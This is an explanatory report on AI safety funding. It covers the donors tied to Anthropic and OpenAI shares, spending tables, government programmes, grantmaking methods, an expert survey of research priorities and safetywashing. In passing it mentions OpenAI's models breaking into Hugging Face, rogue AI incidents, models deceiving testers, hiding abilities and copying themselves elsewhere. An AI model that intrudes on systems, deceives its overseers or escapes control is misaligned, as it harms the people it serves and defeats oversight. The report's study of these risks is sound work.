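The damage spread to organisations that had never relied on FTX. More applicants now needed money from the remaining donors, and Moskovitz's fortune had shrunk that year as technology shares fell. Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would pause most new commitments in its long-term programmes, including AI risk, and raise its standard for grants. A project that would have received money in October could therefore be turned down in December, although neither the danger nor the quality of the research had changed.

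FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying creditors. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. They may still end up depending on several donors who all own shares in the same industry.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including those its underwriters had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026). The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

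Four sources of giving could follow. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) reports their sizes at different share prices, so the table converts them all to the offering price of $83.

| Source | Approximate value at $83 a share | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company | $70 billion | No timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
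| Anthropic's matching gifts to employees' pledges | $46 billion | No fixed date |
| Founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Mostly after up to a year |

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the donation scheme. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge and one for each that newer staff pledge. Many employees will probably put their shares in donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a charity.

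The founders' pledges are the least certain. Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided how much to give, when or to whom. The pledges' value has also risen quickly. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts it at $37.8 billion at the February valuation and nearly $80 billion in October. It reached $112 billion at the offering price.

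OpenAI is a different case because a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint its board. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) puts the stake at about $130 billion, but it would be worth about $220 billion at the $850 billion valuation that OpenAI reached earlier in 2026. An OpenAI co-founder runs the foundation's AI resilience team, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, so the team's grants are hardly independent of the company.

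Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026) stresses in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this is a model's projection and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated in May that the increase would be at least $37 billion a year. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so either sum would add about 6%.

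Only part of this money will go to AI safety. Anthropic says it will keep doing safety research in-house and use its fund for other kinds of giving, perhaps including help for workers affected by AI. The company's recent commitments include $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people in non-profits and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. Coefficient Giving also expects more money to go to global health, and in July it raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

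### Whether funders protect the companies

Donors who own AI shares lose money if regulation or bad publicity lowers their value. They might therefore prefer to fund research that helps companies fix their models rather than campaigns to stop the companies from building new ones. Applicants can guess what a donor would dislike and leave it out of their proposals without being told to.

Some effective altruists fear that Anthropic's money will distort the field. They expect the company's employees to favour technical research in their donations, because Anthropic believes that alignment is solvable and that building stronger models helps to solve it. Campaigners for a halt to AI development would then struggle to compete for recruits with well-paid research jobs. This could happen even if every donor were sincere, since people who thought Anthropic was making the danger worse would be less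 likely to work there and own its shares.

Good Ventures stopped funding MIRI, Republican think tanks and research on AI consciousness. Concern for its reputation explains these decisions better than a bias in favour of Anthropic does, since neither the think tanks nor the consciousness research particularly threatens Anthropic. Tax law explains another gap in funding, because American private foundations cannot fund political campaigns and face tight limits on paying for lobbying.

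Other donors have supported people who want to restrain the companies. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause, despite his investment in Anthropic. Buterin gave the institute $665 million, and it has since campaigned against building superintelligence.

Coefficient Giving has given a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate. Stan uses the case to show how much outside scrutiny already depends on philanthropy. The case shows that a safety donor will pay people who examine an AI company, but not that the donor would welcome criticism of a company whose shares it owned, because Moskovitz and Tuna's investment was in Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

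The evidence therefore shows conflicts of interest but not a general pattern of funders protecting companies. A better test would compare rejected proposals with accepted ones and check whether work critical of the companies did worse than other work of similar quality. Funders publish many of their grants but rarely disclose the proposals they reject.

### When AI shares fall

There is better evidence that a falling market can reduce the money available. AI shares dropped sharply in early November 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's listing, and Anthropic's own share price was soon unstable. The company's fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts were together worth about $156 billion when the shares traded at $95 on their first day, and about $144 billion when they closed at $87.64 on 23 November. The $12 billion fall in three trading days was more than Coefficient Giving had directed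 to all causes since 2014.

No charity lost a grant because of those three days, since almost none of the shares could yet be sold or given away. A fund can also keep its grants steady through a bad year if it has sold some shares beforehand and kept the cash. But Anthropic's founders and many of its employees can't do that yet, and the Public Benefit Fund's design increases its exposure to Anthropic's value. The company's board may add another 2% of Anthropic to the fund each time the company's value rises by half above a set level, so in a boom the fund could receive more shares while those it already holds rise in value.

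Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Whether this is harmful depends partly on why the shares fall. If investors sell because AI has stopped improving, the danger may also be receding, and safety research will need less money. Some effective altruists recommend owning AI shares for this reason, a strategy they call mission hedging. The donor becomes richer if AI advances quickly, which is when safety research matters most.

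The hedge fails if technology shares fall while AI keeps improving. Higher interest rates or too much borrowing could cause that. So could a serious accident, which would make safety research more urgent just as its donors became poorer. To guard against this, a donor would need to hold some money outside technology shares.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Safety donors and AI companies also opposed each other in the campaign for the American midterm elections of November 2026. Super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, did much of the spending. Leading the Future, the best-known pro-industry committee, began in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI.

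Leading the Future was in trouble by mid-October 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It had spent only $28.4 million and reported no new donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff protested. The group had spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

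Safety groups were raising money at the same time. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California politician who has long worked on AI safety. Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards, but has ruled out using the shares in its Public Benefit Fund for lobbying or political donations.

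Hashim describes a safety coalition willing to outspend Leading the Future, but a large part of its money came from an AI company. Employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic also gave to the safety side. These donations make it hard to describe the contest as the industry against outside donors, as Sacks does, or to treat the industry as united against regulation. Hashim thinks money mattered less than the rogue AI incidents of the preceding months, after which voters overwhelmingly wanted regulation.

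## How much is spent on safety research, and by whom

In 2016 Karnofsky considered AI risk neglected because only a few organisations were working on it. It is less neglected now: donors gave roughly $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These sums are still tiny compared with the cost of building AI. They leave out most of what companies and governments spend on safety, and nobody has a reliable total for the whole field.

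### Growth since 2017

The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. 80,000 Hours put effective altruist spending at about $40 million in 2019, and Ord gave a range for 2020 in the book *The Precipice*. For 2025 and 2026, the best source is *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of donors that the grant-making platform Manifund keeps up to date. The table shows how these estimates differ in coverage.

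| Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | The whole field |
| 2019 | $40 million | Effective altruist donors |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Work on reducing the risk from AI |
| 2022 | $73 million | Open Philanthropy alone |
| 2025 | $566 million | Eight funders |
| 2026 | $1.85 billion (expected) | Thirteen funders |

Estimated spending rose from $9 million to $566 million in eight years, doubling about every 16 months. The 2025 figure leaves out companies, governments and many small donors, so total spending across the field may have grown even faster.

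Coefficient Giving's own figures show the recent trend more clearly because they count the same kinds of work each year, covering technical safety research, security, and training people and building organisations. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to this work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It is hurrying partly because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and partly because it wants safety organisations to be large enough to use the new donations that may soon reach them.

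### The main donors

The table gives each funder's grants in millions of dollars, with the basis for the 2026 figure.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Guess from grants it was preparing in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target from a hiring page it has since removed |
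| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | The most it plans to give in all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | Its own target |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Grants recommended in its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Guess |
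| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Projection from grants up to 1 November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | 10 | Guess from a pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Projection from grants up to 1 November |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Money left in the fund it replaced |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

Longview advises wealthy donors, and Schmidt Sciences is the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Astralis and GTR are European. The total for 2025 is probably somewhat low because there is no figure that year for Astralis, which distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

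Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the 2025 total and would supply 54% of the 2026 total. Some of the smaller funds get money from the same donors. Tallinn is giving $34 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 and Moskovitz is giving $29 million, and both also fund Lightcone Commons. These are separate gifts, so the table does not count them twice, but it has fewer independent sources of money than funds.

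Even for Coefficient Giving in 2025, there are three different totals. Its public list of grants on transformative AI comes to $324 million. Its own figure for safety, security and building up the field is $351 million. The $409 million in the table is the public list plus $85 million from a second fund, for opportunities to reduce global catastrophic risks. Some of that $85 million may have little to do with AI.

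The largest guess in the table is $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. By November it had not published a list of those grants.

Forecasts for other funders have changed a great deal within months. Longview's expected total was $350 million in the summer and $200 million by November. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to give $14–28 million in its main round but recommended $63 million.

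If the OpenAI Foundation gave only $130 million in 2026, and Longview and Macroscopic gave no more than they did in 2025, the total would still be about $1.5 billion, more than two and a half times the 2025 total. The rapid growth therefore doesn't depend on the weakest figures, although it does depend on Coefficient Giving's forecast.

### Money counted twice and money left out

Some funders in the table give money to others. Coefficient Giving awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot, a training organisation that also makes grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund made about $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August, is giving most of its last $2.8 million to existing applicants through Lightcone Commons. Even if all of BlueDot's grants came from Coefficient Giving, these overlaps would add up to about $17 million, or 1%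 of the 2026 total.

Adding the income of research groups to the table would cause a larger error. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of one such group, so much of FAR.AI's $30 million is already in the table.

Coefficient Giving invests in AI and biosecurity companies, but it normally donates its shares in them to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its policy grants independent of any financial interest. The same dollar can therefore count both as an investment in AI safety and as a donation to fight malaria.

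The table also leaves out many smaller sums. The Future of Life Institute made eight grants worth $7.1 million in 2025. The Hewlett Foundation awarded $3.4 million to study AI and biosecurity risks, including whether AI's scores in biology tests reflect what it can do in a real laboratory, according to the UVA School of Data Science. Manifund's Trace database lists more than 800 funders and $3.5 billion in grants since 2007. Most of those funders are too small to change the annual totals much.

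### Large awards and when the money arrives

Funders usually report what they have committed, and a commitment made in one year can pay for several years of work. The table lists some of the largest recent awards, all from Coefficient Giving except Nvidia's.

| Recipient | Award | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| British researchers (from Nvidia) | $250 million of computing | 5 | $50 million |
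| Resolution | $160 million | – | – |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million | 2 | $35 million |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | 3 | $23 million |
| BlueDot Impact | $25.6 million | 3 | $8.5 million |

The awards to Redwood and to Epoch, which collects data on AI progress, total about $138 million, but the two groups will spend only about $58 million of this in an average year. Because commitments are growing quickly, spending on research in 2026 will probably be well below $1.85 billion.

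Coefficient Giving says its $160 million grant to Resolution is its largest ever for AI safety. Resolution is a new organisation, led by Geoffrey Irving, that plans to use AI to speed up theoretical and experimental work on alignment. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is base funding, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the researchers need. Resolution will pass some of the base funding to other research groups as grants, so that money could also be counted twice in spending totals.

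Published records and payments can lag far behind these commitments. By mid-October 2026, Coefficient Giving's two public lists contained about $287 million in grants for the year, less than a third of its $1 billion forecast. Neither list included Resolution's award. Inside Philanthropy reported in September that the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million for all its programmes but had paid out just under $200 million.

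Nvidia's award consists of computing power, so universities can't use it to pay salaries. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), British cloud companies will supply the computing, but Nvidia has not yet settled which companies or on what terms. Groups led by Oxford and University College London, along with Imperial College, will study the safety of AI agents and the security of open models. Nvidia also plans to invest in five British start-ups whose work includes quantum computing and treatments for brain disease, but that investment should not be counted as spending on safety research.

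trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AI's capabilities and safety must improve together. Nvidia sells the chips, so providing the computing may cost it much less than $250 million. The value to researchers depends on whether they would otherwise have bought the same computing.

Other companies support safety research with their own products. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per project in credits for Tinker, the company's service for retraining models. Researchers can use the credits to study whether an open model's safeguards survive retraining, or whether teaching a model one narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in general.

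### What governments pay for

In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to the task force that became the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and does its own research. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for outside researchers that opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million.

The fund has since grown to £27 million, or roughly $36 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applicants from 42 countries entered the first round and 60 won grants. The winners include economists studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, is using its grant to develop an AI system with as little ability as possible to pursue its own goals.

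Only part of the £27 million fund is public money. Its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, as well as public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Counting the whole fund as government spending and then adding company and charitable grants would therefore count some money twice.

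Canada's contribution is small. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects in the fund, each receiving $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. One tries to estimate the chance of failures so rare that ordinary testing would never find them. The four bring Canada's national AI safety research programme to 16 projects.

In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AI Forge funds university research on interpretability, control and reliability through one-year awards of about $1.5 million. The National Science Foundation had also set aside $20 million for safety research in 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy.

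These programmes are small compared with the largest private grants. The Alignment Project's total funding is less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving promised to Resolution. But governments also support safety research through ordinary university budgets, and it is unclear how much of that to count. Estimates of what universities spent on AI safety in 2023, excluding effective altruist grants and the National Science Foundation's programme, range from $220,000 to $64 million. The low figure counts only academics close to effective altruism, and the high one includes a share of general research on subjects such as reliability.

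### What companies spend

Frontier AI companies probably employ a large share of the world's safety researchers, but they rarely publish what this costs. Their gifts to outside researchers are easier to count. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* reports a $7.5 million contribution by the company to the Alignment Project. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up in late 2023. The fund announced its most recent grants in December 2025 and now appears to be winding down.

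One way to estimate a company's internal spending is to multiply the number of its safety researchers by their average salary, then double the result to cover offices, benefits and computing. For 2023, this gave a combined estimate of about $32 million (range $19–54 million) for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture. The method probably underestimates spending at companies that use a lot of computing power in safety experiments. The 2023 figure is also badly out of date, since these companies have grown enormously.

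OpenAI's "superalignment" team shows why a promise is a poor substitute for a published budget. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it then had to the new team. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

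The promise would also have become less generous over time. If a company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of its 2023 total would be only 2.5% of its 2026 total. A pledge based on current computing power would grow with that total but would be no easier for outsiders to check.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very capable systems. The highest overall grade in the summer 2025 edition was a C+, for Anthropic. The grades can't be turned into spending figures, because a company might spend heavily on safety research and still have a weak plan for emergencies.

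The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. These steps implement the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Unless the standards set a minimum size or budget for safety teams, a company could keep its promise with a handful of people or by renaming an existing team. The auditors may learn how much each company spends on safety, but the public will find out only if someone publishes the figures.

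### Researchers and papers

Counting people avoids some of the problems with using budget figures. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Around 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and the rest worked on subjects such as policy and governance. The estimate covers people whose main concern is the risk from advanced AI, so it leaves out most university researchers who study bias or privacy.

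Even companies that talked a great deal about safety had few people working on it in 2023. The four companies in the spending estimate together had an estimated 25 to 95 safety researchers among roughly 3,200 employees, or about 1–3%. The range is wide because outsiders had to guess who counted as a safety researcher. Someone who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, for example, may work in a product team and have a job title that doesn't mention safety.

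Donors are now paying for many more people to enter the field. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 in a year. By November 2026, BlueDot had given 95 grants, averaging about $59,000, to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity.

Safety's share of research papers also depends on which papers are counted. Bengio and colleagues put it at 1–3% of AI publications in 2023, while Silva and Oduro found 6.4% at ten leading conferences in 2025. Growth in safety's share explains part of the gap, since the average in Silva and Oduro's sample for 2020 to 2025 was 3.1%, close to the top of Bengio and colleagues' range.

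Widening or narrowing the definition of safety makes a much larger difference. If research on the harms AI does to people and groups also counts, the share in 2025 rises from 6.4% to about 12%. If only papers on control, deception by AI, dangerous capabilities and biological risks count, the share for 2020–2025 falls to 0.04%, or about one paper in 2,500. The narrow count misses relevant work, since an interpretability paper might help to prevent a catastrophe without mentioning one. But it shows that the number of safety papers can rise without much more work on the dangers that worry Coefficient Giving.

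### Safety and the cost of building AI

The 2026 total for donors is less than 2% of the $100 billion a year that Jones thought straightforward to justify. EA Crux Project's *Pre-TAI Capital Deployment* puts large technology companies' capital spending on AI, mainly chips and data centres, at about $180 billion in 2024 and $250–280 billion in 2025. At the midpoint of the 2025 range, $265 billion, companies invested about $470 for every dollar that donors gave to safety.

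This comparison understates safety spending because it leaves out safety research inside companies and governments. It also compares two different kinds of spending. Data centres serve customers as well as researchers and last for several years, while most grants pay for people. Comparing research budgets alone would be fairer, but companies don't publish the necessary figures.

The gap between companies' capital spending on AI and donors' funding for safety research may be narrowing. Even if capital spending doubled in 2026, companies would invest about $290 for each dollar that donors expect to give. Much of the narrowing comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, and would disappear if its budget returned to the 2025 level.

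The ratio also changes a great deal with the definition of safety. Suppose the companies used a hypothetical 1% or 5% of their 2025 capital spending to test models, make them more reliable and prevent misuse. A broad definition would count all of that money as safety spending.

| What counts as safety | Safety spending in 2025 | Capital spending on AI per dollar of safety spending |
|---|---|---|
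| Donors' grants only | $0.57 billion | $470 |
| Grants and 1% of capital spending | $3.2 billion | $82 |
| Grants and 5% of capital spending | $13.8 billion | $19 |

If 5% of capital spending counts as safety, the ratio falls from 470:1 to 19:1 without any extra research. A company can therefore choose a wide definition of safety spending to look responsible, and a campaigner can choose a narrow one to show that safety is underfunded.

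For a donor, the right definition of safety research depends on what companies would do without the grant. Companies have commercial reasons to make products reliable, since customers won't pay for an agent that deletes their files. They have much less reason to fund research that might show their next model is too dangerous to build. A donor worried mainly about extinction should therefore exclude most reliability work. By that measure, safety research is still scarce despite its growth over the past two years.

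## Whether more money buys more safety

A grant makes AI safer only if it brings in people who would otherwise have done something else, those people then find something useful, and AI companies use it. Redwood Research's work on AI control, which tries to keep a system safe even if the system is working against its operators, has met most of these conditions. Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute helped pay for it. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind and staff of the UK AI Security Institute have endorsed the approach, though an endorsement doesn't show that any system became safer.

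Many grants achieve less. The work might have happened anyway, the results might improve a test score without reducing the danger, or a company might ignore a good method because it makes a product slower or more expensive.

### Money, people or judgement

The field has lacked different things at different times. In 2015 Open Philanthropy found fewer strong proposals than it had expected, and after FTX collapsed in 2022, good projects ran short of money. Some grantmakers now say the main shortage is of people who can judge proposals.

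A former member of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team roughly estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. If donors give the $1.85 billion they expect to give this year, that would average $31–62 million per grantmaker. Three people on Coefficient Giving's technical safety team evaluated more than $140 million in grants in 2025.

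The former grantmaker regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient Giving paused its open call for AI governance proposals partly to give its staff more time to look for projects themselves. That work includes finding people to start new organisations and persuading applicants to attempt something larger. Some donors also hold back until someone they trust can vet the projects, so hiring more grantmakers could bring in more money.

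This account comes from someone who was urging readers to become grantmakers and was about to join another funder. Outsiders can't check the account without seeing the rejected proposals. The writer also describes skilled people as scarce throughout the field, so each new grantmaker may mean one fewer researcher.

The shortages of money and talent are also hard to separate. Of 31 experts in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. Higher salaries can attract experienced engineers within months, but they can't quickly produce many people with five years' experience of alignment research.

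Some critics think hiring grantmakers will never be enough, because the work of judging grants grows with the money. They would rather funders offered prizes, or promised in advance to buy a product that meets a set standard. A $10 million prize for private spaceflight led 26 teams to spend more than $100 million between them. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and by 2020 three vaccines had qualified.

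Funders who reward the development of a spacecraft or a vaccine can recognise success, because anyone can see whether a spacecraft has flown and regulators know how to test a vaccine. Nobody has an equally good test of whether an AI system is aligned, so a large prize for alignment might go to work that only appears to achieve it. Prizes make more sense for narrower results, such as reproducing an important experiment.

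### How funders combine several opinions

The simplest way for several people to judge a proposal is to average their scores. In *Our grantmaking process*, the ARM Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from AI, says that its evaluators score each application from −5 to +5 and that it approves those whose average passes a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. If three evaluators gave a project scores of 5, 2 and −1, the average would be 2 and the fund would reject it.

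The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly advises Jaan Tallinn on grants, could well fund the same project. Each evaluator states how valuable it would be to give each project its first dollar, its next dollar and so on. The fund says an algorithm then lets the evaluators take turns allocating money to whatever they value most at that point. Its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that this favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone quite likes.

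The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had twelve evaluators in three groups: Main, Freedom and Fairness. The fund also calculated what an imaginary evaluator with the average of their opinions would recommend, and allocated about a tenth of the money on that basis. The table shows four of the results, from the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average evaluator | Total |
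|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| FAR.AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| METR | $192,000 | $265,000 | $15,000 | $76,000 | $548,000 |

MIRI got 97% of its money from the Freedom group and nothing from the average evaluator, while FAR.AI got most of its money from the average evaluator. A system that relied only on averages would probably have given MIRI much less. The fund recommended $34.3 million across the whole round, although it had expected $10–20 million, so a lack of projects worth funding evidently did not limit its spending.

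Letting one enthusiast decide makes it easier for bad projects to get funded. If ten people judge a worthless project, the most optimistic of them may well overrate it, and only that person's opinion counts. The method suits a field in which a few projects might achieve a great deal and most failures only waste money. It is riskier for projects that could do harm, such as research that makes AI more capable.

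Lightcone Commons offers a similar method to any donor. It also tries to solve a timing problem. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) writes that investors want to be first into a good company, whereas donors want to be last into a good charity, because they can spend their own money on something else if others pay first. Lightcone Commons therefore has donors who want to fund the same project share the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

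Suppose Ana has $3 million to give and Ben has $1 million. Ana would give a project up to $100,000, and Ben would give it up to $150,000.

- They share the first $100,000 in the ratio 3:1, so Ana pays $75,000 and Ben pays $25,000.
- Ben pays the other $50,000 alone, because Ana doesn't think the project needs it.
- The project receives $150,000, and each of them has paid $75,000.
- A 5% fee adds $7,500 to the bill, of which $3,000 goes to evaluators and $4,500 to the platform.

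Ana and Ben can choose projects themselves or let evaluators choose for them. Habryka advises donors to allow about 50 hours if they choose projects, or 10 hours if they choose evaluators. Each evaluator, however, still needs at least 40–50 hours to get started and 20–30 hours for every later round. The platform can make better use of the few people able to judge grants, and its fees may attract more of them, since an evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000.

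### Which research money could speed up

O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers where extra money would help. They invited 515 people, mostly authors of relevant papers, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. The survey divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, and respondents rated only those they knew about. They said how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two statements:

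- *Importance*: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage.
- *Tractability*: an extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

In the survey, an area's "promise" is the product of its two average ratings. The table shows some of the highest-ranked areas, followed by some that experts considered important but harder to advance. The number of ratings is in brackets.

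| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities models will gain as they grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| Testing whether models could help make weapons of mass destruction | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| Testing models for deception and scheming | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| Finding abilities that models hide or that nobody has measured | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) |
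| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Stopping a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) |

The exact order of the survey's ranking means little because only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, it would have dropped from first place to sixth. The survey left out 29 areas because too few people rated them. The high marks for monitoring agents and finding hidden abilities are better evidence because they came from more people.

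All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a strong signal for funders, but it is weaker because the respondents had a stake in the answer. The survey encouraged people to rate the areas they worked in, and most researchers think $10 million would achieve something in their own field.

The low ratings for security are more informative, because the respondents had no obvious reason to understate what money could do. Preventing the theft of a model may require new hardware, secure suppliers and years of engineering, so $10 million would pay for little of the work. Coefficient Giving's later grant to Resolution was 16 times as large, so a budget big enough for this kind of work is now conceivable.

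### Ambitious work and interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether the way funders choose projects discourages ambitious work. The survey shows how this could happen unintentionally. A project that needs eight years will do badly if judges ask for measurable progress in two, and, consistent with this, abstract theory ranked near the bottom. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put long-term work at a disadvantage.

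Nine of the 15 top-ranked areas are about evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm. A company can use such work to discover that its model is deceptive, but researchers still have to learn how to build one that isn't. A donor who followed the ranking closely could end up funding excellent ways to detect harm but no way to stop it.

Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving say they often push applicants to be more ambitious. That probably helps researchers who could use a larger team. It helps less if a researcher has an unusual theory that may show no results before the grant runs out. Such a researcher might do better under a system in which one enthusiastic evaluator is enough to approve a grant.

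Researchers also disagree about whether too much effort has gone into interpretability. Silva and Oduro found that it was one of the most common subjects among the safety papers they counted, while very few of those papers dealt with deception or dangerous capabilities. The surveyed experts ranked tests for deception and dangerous capabilities highest, which suggests that the field could usefully shift some effort towards them. But the experts also rated interpretability highly, and they were judging the value of *extra* money, so they evidently thought that more funding for it would still be useful.

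The two kinds of work also depend on each other. If a model can tell when someone is testing it, its behaviour in the test may not show what it would do elsewhere, but examining its internals might reveal this. The case for funding interpretability therefore depends partly on whether its methods can catch a deceptive model that ordinary tests miss. A method that only produces a plausible description of what a model is doing would be much less useful.

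### Safetywashing

Research can also appear to succeed when it hasn't. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety tests measure anything other than a model's general ability. If they don't, a company can train a larger model, get higher "safety" scores and present ordinary progress as safety research, which the paper calls safetywashing.

Ren and colleagues compared 26 chat models in three steps:

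1. They collected the models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table, *B*, with a row for each model, and rescaled every test to the same average and spread.
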